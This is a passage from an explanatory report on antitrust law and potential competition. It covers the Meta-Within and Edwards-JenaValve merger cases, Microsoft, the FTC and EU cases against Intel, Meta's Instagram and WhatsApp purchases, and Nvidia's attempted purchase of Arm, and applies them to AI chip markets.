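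Judge Edward Davila heard the evidence over seven days in December 2022 and refused to block the deal, though he agreed with the FTC on much of the law. He accepted that virtual reality fitness apps were a separate, concentrated market. He also accepted both theories as valid grounds for a claim, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta-Within Deal* (2023). For the actual theory, he required a reasonable probability of entry, which he took to mean noticeably more than 50%, and rejected the stricter standard of "clear proof".

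The FTC lost on the facts. Meta plainly had the money and the engineers, but it had no experience producing workout classes and no studio to film them in. The main evidence of a plan was that Meta staff had discussed in 2021 turning Beat Saber, a rhythm game the company owned, into a fitness product with the exercise company Peloton. The judge was not persuaded that this was a workable way to enter the market. He concluded that Meta lacked the "available feasible means" to build its own app, as the National Law Review explains.

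The FTC and Meta also disagreed about which evidence should count. Objective evidence covers a company's resources, skills and incentives, and subjective evidence what its managers wrote and believed. The FTC wanted the judge to disregard Meta's internal doubts about whether it could build an app. He gave weight to the objective evidence but treated those doubts as relevant too. Meta's enthusiasm for fitness proved little by itself, because a company that sells headsets benefits from popular fitness apps whoever makes them.

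The perceived theory also failed. Applied Antitrust (2025), a set of teaching materials, notes that the judge found the evidence insufficient on both theories. Meta was an obvious candidate to enter, but the FTC also needed to show that existing app makers had behaved differently because Meta might enter.

A company that intends to enter a market by acquisition has little reason to draw up a detailed plan for building its own product, and its lawyers may advise against one. A court that insists on such a plan will miss some companies that would have entered on their own. But if money and general ability were enough, the largest technology companies would be potential entrants almost everywhere, and the government could challenge nearly anything they bought. Judge Davila's approach reduces the risk of treating a company as a potential entrant when it isn't one, but increases the risk of missing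 a real one.

The FTC did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Meta completed the purchase, and the FTC dismissed its own administrative case on 24 February 2023, according to e-Competitions (2023). Cernak (2023), an antitrust lawyer, did not consider the result a complete loss for the agency, because the judge had accepted much of its legal argument about actual potential competition.

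### Edwards and two heart valves

Three years later the FTC won a case about products that were not yet on sale in the United States. *Federal Trade Commission v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns treatments for severe aortic regurgitation, in which a heart valve fails to close and blood flows backwards. The only treatment that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved was open-heart surgery. Only two small companies, JenaValve and JC Medical, had US clinical trials under way for replacement valves for this condition that a doctor can insert through a catheter.

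Edwards, a large maker of heart valves, agreed to buy JC Medical on 22 July 2024 and JenaValve a day later, without telling JenaValve about the first deal. When the news came out, a JenaValve employee said that Edwards had "just bought the AR market".

Edwards paid $115 million for JC Medical, just below the $119.5 million at which it would have had to file an HSR notification, and separately invested $25 million in JC Medical's parent company. It closed the purchase without filing. Emails showed that the parties had discussed the filing threshold during negotiations. The purchase resembles those in the drug study by Cunningham and colleagues, which found overlapping deals clustered just below the same kind of threshold. It may still have done some good, since JC Medical's parent had planned to shut its US operations unless it found a buyer or other funding.

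The JenaValve deal, worth up to $945 million, did require a filing. The FTC sued in August 2025, and on 9 January 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the purchase while the FTC's own proceedings continued. At this stage, the FTC only had to raise sufficiently serious questions about the deal, not prove a violation.

The FTC avoided the difficulties of the Meta case by arguing that Edwards and JenaValve were already competing. According to Law360, the judge did not analyse the deal as a potential-competition case. He defined the market as the research, development and sale of these valves in the United States. That made the two companies current competitors in development, so the FTC did not need to prove that either would enter.

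Edwards objected that no court had accepted such a market for products that were not yet on sale. The judge relied partly on a 2023 appeals court ruling about Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing equipment. That court had accepted a market for cancer tests in which only one company had a test on sale and the others were still developing theirs. But it also said that the mere chance that some company might someday invent a competing product would be too speculative.

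The companies' own documents supplied most of the evidence of competition:

- JC Medical's valve fitted patients with larger hearts. JenaValve told its board that this made it urgent to develop a larger valve of its own.
- A JenaValve presentation gave pressure from its rival four times as a reason to start a trial in lower-risk patients sooner.
- JC Medical at first supplied its valve free of charge to a hospital that was taking part in both companies' trials.
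- After the FTC sued, Edwards's chief executive told the team working on the former JC Medical valve to go faster.

Edwards's economist calculated that Edwards would still gain $76 million by developing the larger sizes of the valve it already owned. The judge replied that this did not answer the question of whether Edwards would develop both valves once it owned both. That question is also central to the model of killer acquisitions.

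Edwards also argued that the harm was too speculative because its probability was below 50%. On average, the FDA approves 80.5% of devices that have reached the stage of JenaValve's valve and 60.9% of those at the stage of Edwards's own. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 49% that both would reach the market. The judge answered that Edwards would have a monopoly as soon as the FDA approved either valve. If the two approvals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.195 × 0.391), or about 92%.

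That answer is not fully convincing. If the FDA approved only one valve, its owner would have a monopoly for some years with or without the merger. The merger affects prices mainly when both valves succeed, which is the 49% case. But the ruling didn't depend on this point, because the merger would immediately end the competition in development, whatever the FDA later decided.

In an ordinary merger, the government can also rely on market shares. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. With shares measured by the hospitals taking part in trials, this merger would have raised the index from 5,356 to 10,000. The judge doubted that such figures should create a presumption of harm when no product is on sale, because economists are less sure that concentration slows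 innovation than that it raises prices. Weil's *FTC’s first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger* describes this as a rejection of the presumption, but the judge wrote that he did not need to decide the question.

Once the government has made an initial case, the companies can rebut it. Edwards tried to do so by pointing to foreign valve makers that might enter the market. Courts usually want new competitors to enter within two or three years. But the experts agreed that approval takes eight and a half years on average from the first US trials, so a newcomer would probably arrive around 2034.

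Edwards also said that JenaValve was too short of money, staff and manufacturing capacity to compete alone. A court accepts that defence only if the weakness has no solution that preserves competition, such as new investors or a different buyer. The judge was not convinced that JenaValve was that weak, or that it needed Edwards in particular to grow. JenaValve had forecast faster sales under Edwards's ownership, but it had sent the same forecast to another possible buyer, Boston Scientific. A court would ask the same questions about an acquired chip start-up that claimed it could not have survived alone.

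The companies abandoned the deal, and the court dismissed the case on 28 January 2026. According to Weil, it was the first time the FTC had persuaded a court to block a merger involving two products that were both years from approval. One trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it gives the government a way to protect a future rival without predicting that rival's entry. The government can use this approach only if the two companies are visibly competing to develop their products.

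### The 2023 Merger Guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department explain their approach to these deals in the 2023 Merger Guidelines. The guidelines don't bind judges, but judges often consult them. Judge Contreras cited a passage under which the agencies may define a market around products that do not exist yet. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman in 2025, told his staff that year that the guidelines would stay in force. The agencies can rewrite them without new legislation, but doing so would not change the court decisions described above.

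Guideline 4 covers potential entrants. Under the actual theory, the agencies look for a reasonable probability that a company would have entered without the merger, and a substantial likelihood that its entry would have reduced concentration or brought other significant benefits. They are willing to infer the probability of entry from objective evidence, such as the company's size, its success in similar markets and its incentive to enter. If entry was reasonably probable, they usually presume that it would have made a real difference. Both positions favour the government more than *Marine Bancorporation* does. The government lost that case because the entry it predicted would have been insignificant. Under the perceived theory, the agencies ask whether companies in the market could reasonably have seen the outsider as a likely entrant, and whether this probably influenced them. They accept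 circumstantial evidence on both points.

Guideline 6 concerns mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position. The agencies first establish that one of the companies is already dominant, from direct evidence or a large and lasting market share. They then ask whether the deal would make that position harder to challenge, for example by raising the cost of switching to another supplier, depriving rivals of customers they need to grow, or removing a nascent threat.

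Under this guideline, a nascent threat can be a company that would help other rivals grow, such as the networking start-up in the earlier example, even if it would never make the same kind of product as the dominant firm. The guideline therefore fits AI chips better than the older theories do, because many small companies in that market supply a component or a layer of software and may never sell a complete alternative to a GPU. Its legal basis is weaker, however, because one of the main Supreme Court decisions supporting it, *Procter & Gamble*, is almost sixty years old, and many judges today expect more economic evidence than the Court did then.

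The ordinary presumption of harm can also apply when the rival is still very small. Under the guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. The rise equals twice the product of the two companies' shares. Nvidia has 89% of the market for separate graphics cards and Intel has 2%, so a full merger of their businesses would add 2 × 89 × 2 = 356 points to an index already near 8,000. The presumption would therefore apply despite Intel's small share. However, Nvidia has bought only a minority stake in Intel, so this calculation would overstate the effect of that purchase.

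### Applying the elements to a chip deal

A regulator or court could work through a chip deal in this order:

1. *Market.* Decide which chips customers treat as substitutes, and whether a few companies dominate their supply. The answer may differ for a large AI laboratory and a small buyer tied to CUDA.
2. *Present rivalry.* Look for signs that the two companies already react to each other, such as bids for the same customer or a launch brought forward because of the other's chip. If they do, the Edwards approach is available, and the government may not need to prove future entry.
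3. *Means of entry.* If they do not yet compete, check whether the future entrant could obtain factory capacity, memory and usable software. A promising design is not enough without them.
4. *Probability and timing.* Look for working samples, committed funding, customer orders and a dated product plan. Without anything like the FDA's approval rates to go by, a court would depend heavily on engineers' testimony and internal documents to decide whether entry was more likely than not, and how soon.
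5. *Effect.* Estimate how far entry would have lowered prices or improved products, and count the other companies that could have done the same.
6. *Perceived threat.* Separately, search the incumbent's pricing and planning documents for decisions it made because it feared this entrant.
7. *Entrenchment.* If the buyer is already dominant, ask whether the deal makes it harder for customers to leave or for other rivals to grow, even if the target would never have sold a competing chip.

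## When is it unlawful to hold back a future rival without buying it?

A dominant firm can stop a future rival without buying it. It can pay customers not to deal with the rival, or redesign its own product so that the rival's no longer works with it. Section 7 doesn't cover this conduct because it involves no acquisition. The main US law against it is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which requires the government to prove that the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it through exclusionary conduct.

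Monopoly power is the power to keep prices well above the competitive level or to shut rivals out. Courts usually infer it from a large market share if something, such as patents or the cost of a factory, prevents new rivals from responding quickly. Being a monopolist is legal, and so is becoming one by selling a better product. Conduct is exclusionary if it keeps rivals out without giving customers anything better. The government must show harm to competition. If the firm answers with a legitimate business reason, the government can try to show that the reason is false or that the harm outweighs it.

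Section 2 therefore protects future rivals only from firms that have a monopoly or are close to having one. But courts applying it ask for much less proof than in merger cases that the rival would have succeeded.

### Netscape and Java

The leading decision is *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Microsoft had about 95% of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible processors. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and people used Windows because most programs ran on it. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and Sun Microsystems' programming technology, Java, could have broken this cycle. Both let developers write programs that would run on many operating systems, and if enough developers had done so, users could have left Windows without losing their programs.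 Neither was an operating system, and neither could yet support the full range of popular programs, so the threat lay mostly in the future.

Microsoft made exclusive deals with fourteen of the fifteen largest internet access providers in North America to promote its browser, Internet Explorer. When many people doubted that Apple would survive, Microsoft threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers, and Apple then made Internet Explorer its default browser. Microsoft also gave Java developers tools that tied their programs to Windows, and misled them about it.

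Microsoft also targeted Intel, because Intel was helping Sun improve Java. According to eWeek's *Microsofts Collateral Damage*, Microsoft offered to withhold support for a set of multimedia instructions in AMD's processors if Intel dropped its own work on software that ran on any operating system. The D.C. Circuit held that Microsoft's threats to Intel violated Section 2, as did the exclusive deals and the deception. Ordinarily, exclusive contracts are unlawful only if they close off roughly 40% or 50% of a market, but the judges held that a monopolist can break the law by closing off less.

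Microsoft also wrote its own version of the software that runs Java programs. Programs made for Microsoft's version didn't work with Sun's, but the D.C. Circuit found this lawful because Microsoft's version ran programs faster on Windows. A monopolist may make an incompatible product if it is really better, even if the incompatibility hurts a rival.

Nobody could prove that Navigator or Java would have grown into a real alternative to Windows, and Microsoft argued that the case should fail for that reason. The judges applied an easier test. They asked whether excluding emerging threats is the kind of conduct that could contribute significantly to keeping a monopoly, and whether Navigator and Java were reasonably such threats when Microsoft acted against them. The judges called this test of causation "rather edentulous" (toothless), but defended it because no court can reconstruct how a technology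 would have developed if a monopolist had left it alone. A stricter test would let monopolists crush unproven competitors freely, and the monopolist is responsible for much of the uncertainty.

A start-up with a 20% chance of success would probably pass this test but fail the one that courts apply to mergers. The law therefore protects an uncertain rival better from sabotage than from a takeover, which seems odd. One justification is that sabotage rarely has any benefits, whereas a takeover may give the start-up money and customers.

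The lenient test is not enough to justify a remedy as drastic as a breakup. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the trial judge's order to split Microsoft into two companies, partly because he had not taken evidence on disputed facts about the remedy. The judges also wanted clearer proof that the conduct had preserved the monopoly before any court ordered a breakup. They noted that six years had passed since the earliest conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

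The government must also show that the conduct excluded somebody. In 2008 the same court ruled for Rambus, a memory technology designer, which the FTC had accused of hiding its patents from an industry standards body. If the body had known about the patents, it might have chosen another technology, or it might only have demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. The FTC had not ruled out the second possibility, in which Rambus's silence raised prices but excluded no rival. Douglas Melamed, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division during the Microsoft appeal and later argued Rambus's case, accepts that the lenient test was enough for a case like Microsoft's. A judge applied that test as recently as 2024, in holding that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly by paying browser and phone makers to make Google the default search engine.

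### When the GPU was the threat

In December 2009 the FTC brought a similar case against Intel, the incumbent in CPUs, with 75% to 85% of sales since 1999. Nvidia was one of the smaller firms that might weaken Intel's position, but much of the *Complaint* (2009) concerned AMD. The FTC alleged that Intel had paid or threatened the largest computer makers to get them to limit their use of AMD's processors, and had altered its compiler (software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions) so that programs ran more slowly on rival chips.

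The rest concerned graphics. Programmers had begun to use GPUs for general calculation, and the FTC alleged that this threatened Intel's CPU monopoly in two ways. A computer maker could pair a good GPU with a cheaper CPU and spend less on Intel's most profitable products. And as high-end CPUs became less important, companies such as Nvidia, AMD and the small Taiwanese firm Via would find it easier to enter the CPU market or expand in it. Like Navigator, GPUs worked alongside the monopolist's product but could make customers less dependent on it. bit-tech's *US Government sues Intel* quotes Nvidia's statement that the more successful it became, the bigger a threat it was to Intel's monopoly.

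Part of the dispute was about chipsets, the chips that link a CPU to the rest of a PC. Many had basic graphics built in, and Nvidia made some for Intel's processors under a 2004 licence. The other part was about separate graphics cards, which plug into the PC through a standard connection called PCI Express.

| What the FTC alleged | What Intel answered | What the final order required |
|---|---|---|
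| Intel stopped Nvidia's chipsets from connecting to its new CPUs, after years of cooperation | The licence did not cover the new CPUs, and chipset graphics were becoming obsolete | Nothing: Intel did not have to license the new connection |
| Intel slowed the connection to separate graphics cards | It had done nothing to degrade PCI Express | Keep PCI Express on its mainstream products for at least six years, without deliberately limiting GPUs in breach of the standard |
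| Intel misled Nvidia about its plans, so Nvidia wasted time and research | It had no duty to disclose confidential plans | Take care that any plans it disclosed were accurate, and tell Nvidia once a year for four years which version of PCI Express to expect |
| Intel charged computer makers far more for its Atom CPU if they used Nvidia's chipset | It sold CPUs and chipsets separately and priced its bundles lawfully | Sell no bundle in which either part was effectively below cost |

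Intel also argued that the market was healthy. Quality-adjusted processor prices had fallen by 42% a year, and Nvidia's research spending had risen from $47 million in 1999 to $856 million in 2008. These figures make it hard to believe that Intel had crippled Nvidia, but they don't show whether prices would have fallen faster, or GPUs would have spread sooner, if Intel had behaved differently.

The chipset complaint was legally the weakest. A monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2004. A 1985 case about ski resorts established a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival. That exception is probably why the FTC stressed that Intel had cooperated with Nvidia for years. Intel replied that the licence covered only the products named in it.

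The FTC sued under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and covers more than the Sherman Act does. As the FTC pointed out when it sued, private plaintiffs can't use a violation of Section 5 to claim triple damages. Intel, where Melamed was by then general counsel, accused the agency of trying to escape the Supreme Court's rules. The FTC still used the Microsoft test for causation almost word for word, alleging that Intel's conduct "reasonably appears capable" of contributing significantly to its monopoly.

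The FTC also claimed that Intel might soon monopolise GPUs. It put Intel's share above 50%, but that figure came from graphics built into chipsets, and Intel sold no separate GPUs. Just over a week before the complaint, Intel had shelved Larrabee, a GPU due in early 2010, as eWeek's *FTC Expands Complaints Against Intel to GPU Market* reported. That made a second monopoly look less likely, but it gave some support to another allegation, that Intel had made misleading promises about when its graphics hardware would be ready.

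### The 2010 settlement

Intel and the FTC settled the case before it reached a hearing. They announced the settlement in August 2010, and the agency made it final that autumn. Intel admitted no violation. It paid no fine because the FTC cannot fine companies for breaking antitrust law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* applied for ten years.

Besides the terms in the table, the order banned Intel from offering lump-sum rebates and from rewarding customers for buying only its chips or for delaying or refusing a competitor's. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) gives the example of a $100 million rebate for a customer that buys 5 million CPUs. Suppose each CPU costs $100 and the customer is thinking of buying the last 500,000 from AMD. Buying them from Intel would cost $50 million but earn the $100 million rebate. To match that offer, AMD would have to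 give its chips away and pay the customer $100 for each one. Intel's average price across all 5 million CPUs would still be $80. Such a rebate can keep out a rival that sells small quantities, even though the monopolist's prices look profitable overall.

The order's rule on bundles dealt with a similar problem. If Intel sold a CPU for $45 alone and $50 with a chipset, a customer would in effect pay $5 for the chipset, and Nvidia would have to charge less than that to win the sale. If the chipset cost Intel $8 to make, the bundle would violate the order.

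Under its settlement with the FTC, Intel could not make a design change that degraded a competitor's product unless Intel proved that the change brought a real benefit to its own. Even a small benefit was enough, no matter how much the change harmed the competitor. AnandTech's *Intel Settles With the FTC* noted that Intel could still slow the PCI Express connection if this improved its CPUs. The FTC kept the right to challenge such a change in a new case, where it could weigh the harm against the benefit.

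Other terms were meant to strengthen Intel's competitors. Intel's patent licences restricted what would happen if another company bought AMD, Nvidia or Via, which made it harder for them to merge or raise money. The order required Intel to offer any buyer a one-year agreement not to sue over patents while they negotiated. Intel also had to confirm to foundries that its competitors' licences allowed them to use outside manufacturers, so that foundries would not turn down the work for fear of a lawsuit.

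### Did the order help GPUs?

The obligation to keep PCI Express lasted until late 2016. The FTC had written in 2010 that it wanted to protect general computing on GPUs as a potential alternative to the CPU, and it applied the obligation to high-performance machines for that reason. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the boom in neural networks. In the years that followed, AI developers mostly ran their work on Nvidia GPUs attached to Intel CPUs through PCI Express, the connection the order protected.

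It is much less clear that Intel would have restricted the connection without the FTC's order. Intel argued that GPUs made its processors more valuable, and that customers who wanted them could switch to AMD if Intel made them hard to use. This argument was weak for servers during most of the 2010s, because Intel sold nearly all server CPUs. It was stronger by 2020, when Nvidia chose AMD's processors for its DGX A100 AI server because they supported a faster version of PCI Express than Intel's server chips did. By then Intel could lose sales if its connection was slow, and its obligation under the order had expired. So the order was probably useful insurance in the years when AMD was weak, but there is no good evidence that it changed what Intel did.

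The FTC's action against Intel didn't save Nvidia's chipset business. Nvidia had announced in October 2009 that it would stop developing chipsets for future Intel processors. In January 2011, Intel agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion in a private settlement, but that didn't bring the business back either. CUDA and demand for AI probably explain far more of Nvidia's later success than anything the FTC did.

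The FTC was right about the larger threat, though. GPUs took over much of the heaviest computing, mainly in data centres, while ordinary PCs still need a capable CPU. In 2009 nobody could have shown that this was more likely than not to happen, and under the Microsoft test the FTC didn't have to. This shows why a lenient test can be useful, but it is only one example, chosen with hindsight. Via, which the order also tried to help, never became an important competitor.

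The settlement was at least quick, taking less than eight months. The FTC (2010) quoted its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, as saying that a final judgment years later might not have brought the same relief.

### Intel's payments to delay AMD's products in Europe

European Union law bans companies from abusing a dominant position. In May 2009, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for two kinds of payment to computer makers. Intel gave them rebates for buying all or nearly all of their processors from it, and it paid them to delay or restrict particular products that used AMD's chips.

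The EU's General Court annulled the rebates part of the case in 2022, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed the result in October 2024. The Commission had tried to show that a competitor as efficient as Intel could not have matched the rebates without selling below cost, but the General Court found serious errors in its calculations.

The EU courts upheld the Commission's finding against Intel's payments for delay. Between 2002 and 2006, Intel paid Acer and Lenovo to postpone notebooks with AMD processors. It paid HP to delay its first AMD-based business desktop in Europe by six months, and then to sell it only to smaller businesses and only directly. EU lawyers call such terms "naked restrictions", because their only purpose is to keep a competitor's product away from customers. The Commission had to analyse the effects of Intel's rebates carefully, because a rebate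 is also a price cut, which customers usually welcome. It did not have to do the same for payments to delay a launch.

The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for these payments in 2023. In December 2025, about nineteen years after the last of the payments, the General Court upheld the finding but reduced the fine to about €237 million, partly because the restrictions had affected relatively few computers.

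AMD survived the delays because it already had other products and customers. An AI chip start-up could run out of money if its only large customer postponed an order by six months, and the incumbent would need to pay only that customer to cause the delay.

### Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp

An acquisition can itself be exclusionary conduct under Section 2. The FTC relied on this in its 2020 suit against Meta, which had bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. It argued that Meta had bought the two companies to remove emerging threats, and it had unusually helpful evidence in a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". By using Section 2, the FTC hoped to avoid having to prove probable entry, which it later failed to do in its case over Within.

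In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because he found that it had no monopoly. He did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as Meta's only sizeable competitor. The judge included TikTok and YouTube as well. He found that people now spent only about 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, on posts from friends. Much of the rest went on videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. When one of these services became unavailable, as TikTok did when India banned it in 2020, many of its users moved to the others.

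The date for judging Meta's market power mattered as much as the market definition. The FTC can seek this kind of order in federal court only if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Judge Boasberg took this to mean that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist in 2025, whatever its position in 2012 or 2014.

A challenge to an old purchase can therefore fail because a new competitor has arrived since, even if the purchase was unlawful when the company made it. One argument for this rule is that an order to sell Instagram would be meant to restore competition, so if TikTok had already done that, a break-up would bring risks and little gain. But customers may have had worse products for years before TikTok arrived, and the rule gives a company a reason to drag out a lawsuit while its market changes. Section 7 doesn't require proof of a monopoly, so it may suit some old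 deals better. Delay can defeat a Section 7 claim too, at least when the plaintiff isn't the federal government. Courts threw out a group of states' case over the same two purchases because the states had waited too long to sue.

The FTC appealed in January 2026. The appeal goes to the D.C. Circuit, which also wrote the Microsoft decision.

### The investigation of Nvidia

Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in October that the Justice Department was continuing a "years-long" antitrust investigation of Nvidia's broader practices, separate from its review of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The department is also examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured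 its Groq deal*.

In November, *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor, in which two US officials said that one of several current investigations was aimed directly at Nvidia and focused on antitrust. Semafor saw no sign that the Justice Department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia and the department declined to comment. In December, *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) described subpoenas concerning illegal chip exports and cited a source who said that Nvidia was not the target.

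The department has not published any antitrust finding against Nvidia. The complaints are known mostly from press reports since 2024. According to those reports, competitors and customers alleged that Nvidia gave higher prices or slower deliveries to buyers who also used other companies' chips, and that it pressed buyers to take its networking equipment along with its GPUs. Nvidia has replied that it wins on merit and that customers are free to choose any supplier.

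If the allegations about prices and deliveries are true, Nvidia's conduct would closely resemble what the FTC accused Intel of. But some buyers always have to wait when chips are scarce, and the Intel order let Intel decide who got chips during a shortage, provided that it did not punish customers for dealing with a competitor. The Justice Department would need evidence, probably from emails or delivery records, that Nvidia made particular buyers wait longer because they had bought from a competitor.

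CUDA would be harder to challenge. Its incompatibility with other companies' chips keeps customers with Nvidia, but Microsoft's version of Java was also incompatible, and the D.C. Circuit allowed it because it worked better. A plaintiff would probably have to prove something more, such as deception or contracts that stopped developers from supporting other chips.

The Justice Department would also have to prove monopoly power, which would raise the question of whether Google's TPUs belong in the same market as Nvidia's GPUs. The FTC lost its case against Meta because of wording in the statute it sued under, but the Justice Department sues under a different one. A judge would still want to know whether Nvidia still had a monopoly, and a current monopoly will be harder to prove each year if Google keeps selling more TPUs to outside customers.

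## How do US regulators assess future competition in chip mergers?

When two chip companies want to merge, the FTC or the Justice Department may have to judge competition between products that are years from sale. An advanced chip takes years to develop and costs a great deal, so a serious project produces plenty of records, which the agencies can demand in a second request.

### Evidence that a chip is coming

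An investigator can start with a company's roadmap, its dated plan for its next products. Chip companies show versions of their roadmaps to large customers, who plan their data centres years ahead. Roadmaps tend to be optimistic. Intel, for example, shelved its Larrabee GPU shortly before it was due. An investigator can get some idea of how far to trust the current roadmap by comparing older ones with what the company delivered.

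A completed design is better evidence of future competition. Engineers call sending the design to the foundry "tape-out". By then the company has spent most of its design budget, and the foundry has its own record of the order. The first chips come back some months later and often need corrections.

Even a working chip may find few customers. Qualcomm left the server CPU business in 2018, partly because too little data-centre software and equipment supported chips based on technology from Arm, a British processor designer. NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), a legal filing, gives this example and adds that Broadcom and Marvell also gave up or redirected similar projects. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Marvell were all experienced chip companies with money to spend.

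Customer trials help show whether a chip will sell. A cloud company may install a few hundred test chips, move some of its code to them and measure the results. Its engineers have little reason to overstate the chip's performance, so their reports are stronger evidence than the seller's. An order with a deposit is stronger still. If the customer used the trial to get a discount from the incumbent, the new chip is affecting prices before its launch.

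Research spending is easy to measure but proves little by itself. A large budget shows that a company is trying to compete, but a small one may mean that it is efficient or that it has no chance of succeeding. Merging companies sometimes cite a small budget to defend their deal. Nvidia and Arm, for example, argued that Intel and AMD could outspend Arm so heavily that Arm would struggle to compete with them on its own.

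Internal documents connect the other evidence because they show what managers thought of a rival's project and what they did about it. A budget request from before the merger talks is fairly reliable, since its author had to persuade colleagues who knew the business. But founders exaggerate their prospects to investors, and sales staff exaggerate threats to get permission for discounts. Documents written once a merger is under discussion are less reliable, because everyone knows that a regulator may read them.

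The agencies also interview customers and competitors. Nvidia and Arm dismissed complaints about their merger as "self-serving objections" from companies that would gain if the FTC blocked it. A competitor may complain because the merger would cut it off from something it needs, or because the merged company would make better products. A complaint is more useful if it includes details investigators can check, such as contract terms or how many months it would take to change supplier.

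This evidence can also show that two companies are already racing to develop a product. Suppose both are working on the next generation of AI chips, and a large customer plans to order from whichever has working samples first. Each company has a reason to hire more engineers and pay for a second attempt at the design before the first has failed. If they merge, the customer can no longer turn to a faster rival, so the extra spending is no longer worthwhile. The merged company may keep both projects but finish them later than the two companies would have separately.

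Changes to a roadmap can show this kind of rivalry. In 2024 Nvidia announced that it would release a new AI chip design every year instead of every two years. If its planning documents gave progress at AMD or Google as a reason, that would be good evidence that rivals' future chips were already forcing Nvidia to move faster. The change would be little evidence of competition if the documents mentioned only customer demand.

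### Owning something that rivals need

A vertical merger combines a company with one that supplies something it uses or sells. The deal doesn't directly remove a competitor, but it can harm future competition if the merged company controls a product that rivals need. The agencies mainly ask whether the company would be able to hurt its rivals by withholding that product or supplying it on worse terms ("ability"), and whether doing so would be profitable ("incentive").

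Ability depends on the alternatives. If rivals could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere, a refusal to supply them would achieve little.

A merged company has an incentive to refuse a license if it would gain more than it lost by refusing. Suppose an owner of chip designs earns a royalty of $5 on every chip a licensee sells, then merges with a chipmaker that earns a profit of $200 on each of its own chips. If the merged company refuses to license a new design, it loses $5 for each chip the licensee can no longer make. If a fraction d of the licensee's customers buy the chipmaker's product instead, it gains an average of $200 × d for each of those lost chips. Refusing is profitable if d is above 2.5%. The incentive to refuse is therefore strong when royalties are small and profits on chips are large.

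A refusal costs more if the licensee's chips help to sell the merged company's other products. Suppose each of the licensee's CPUs would have led, on average, to an extra $50 of profit on GPUs. A refusal then costs $55, so d has to be above 27.5%. Much of the argument over Nvidia and Arm was about whether Nvidia's situation was more like the first example or the second.

### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

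Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy Arm from the Japanese company SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its processor technology instead of selling chips. Some customers license a finished CPU design, while others license only the instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out) and design their own CPU around it. Arm had more than a thousand licensees, and the industry called it a "Switzerland" because it was neutral among them, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon.

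In December 2021 the FTC voted 4–0 to challenge the deal. The two companies did not compete with each other, as the law firm Skadden (2021) explained, but Nvidia competed with many of Arm's customers. In a later statement, the FTC listed three markets in which it had alleged harm:

- processors for advanced driver-assistance systems in cars
- DPU SmartNICs, networking processors that make data-centre servers more secure and efficient
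- Arm-based CPUs for cloud computing companies

The three products the FTC chose did not include GPUs. Regulators in Britain and the European Union were also worried about GPUs for data centres, as well as chips for gaming and several other uses, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The FTC may have left GPUs out because a competing GPU depends less directly on an Arm licence than those three products do.

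Critics of the Nvidia-Arm deal told regulators they feared Nvidia would charge its competitors more for Arm's technology or keep the newest designs from them (Fortune, 2021). The FTC had two further objections.

One of the FTC's concerns about Nvidia buying Arm was confidential information. A licensee may tell Arm about a product long before launch so that Arm's engineers can help with it. If Nvidia owned Arm, it might learn what its competitors were planning. Licensees might also share less with Arm, which could worsen or delay their chips even if Nvidia never looked at their plans. Nvidia and Arm replied that the FTC had exaggerated how much confidential information licensees shared.

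The FTC also alleged that Arm would stop developing features that could harm Nvidia's business. This resembles a killer acquisition of a single feature. It would be very hard to detect, because licensees would never learn what an independent Arm might have designed.

Nvidia and Arm said they would have neither the ability nor the incentive to cause this harm. Arm's customers could switch to RISC-V, a free instruction set, and Arm's existing contracts limited what a new owner could do. Nvidia already used a RISC-V core in its own networking processor, BlueField, which shows that RISC-V was a workable alternative for at least some products. Switching would have been much harder for a company with years of software written for Arm.

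On incentive, Nvidia argued that it wanted more companies to make good Arm-based CPUs. Intel and AMD dominated CPUs for PCs and data centres, and Nvidia expected stronger competition to lower CPU prices and leave customers with more to spend on GPUs. This argument is reasonable for CPUs but much weaker for car processors and networking chips, two of the FTC's three markets. Nvidia sold its own products in both, so a customer who bought a competitor's chip had less need for Nvidia's.

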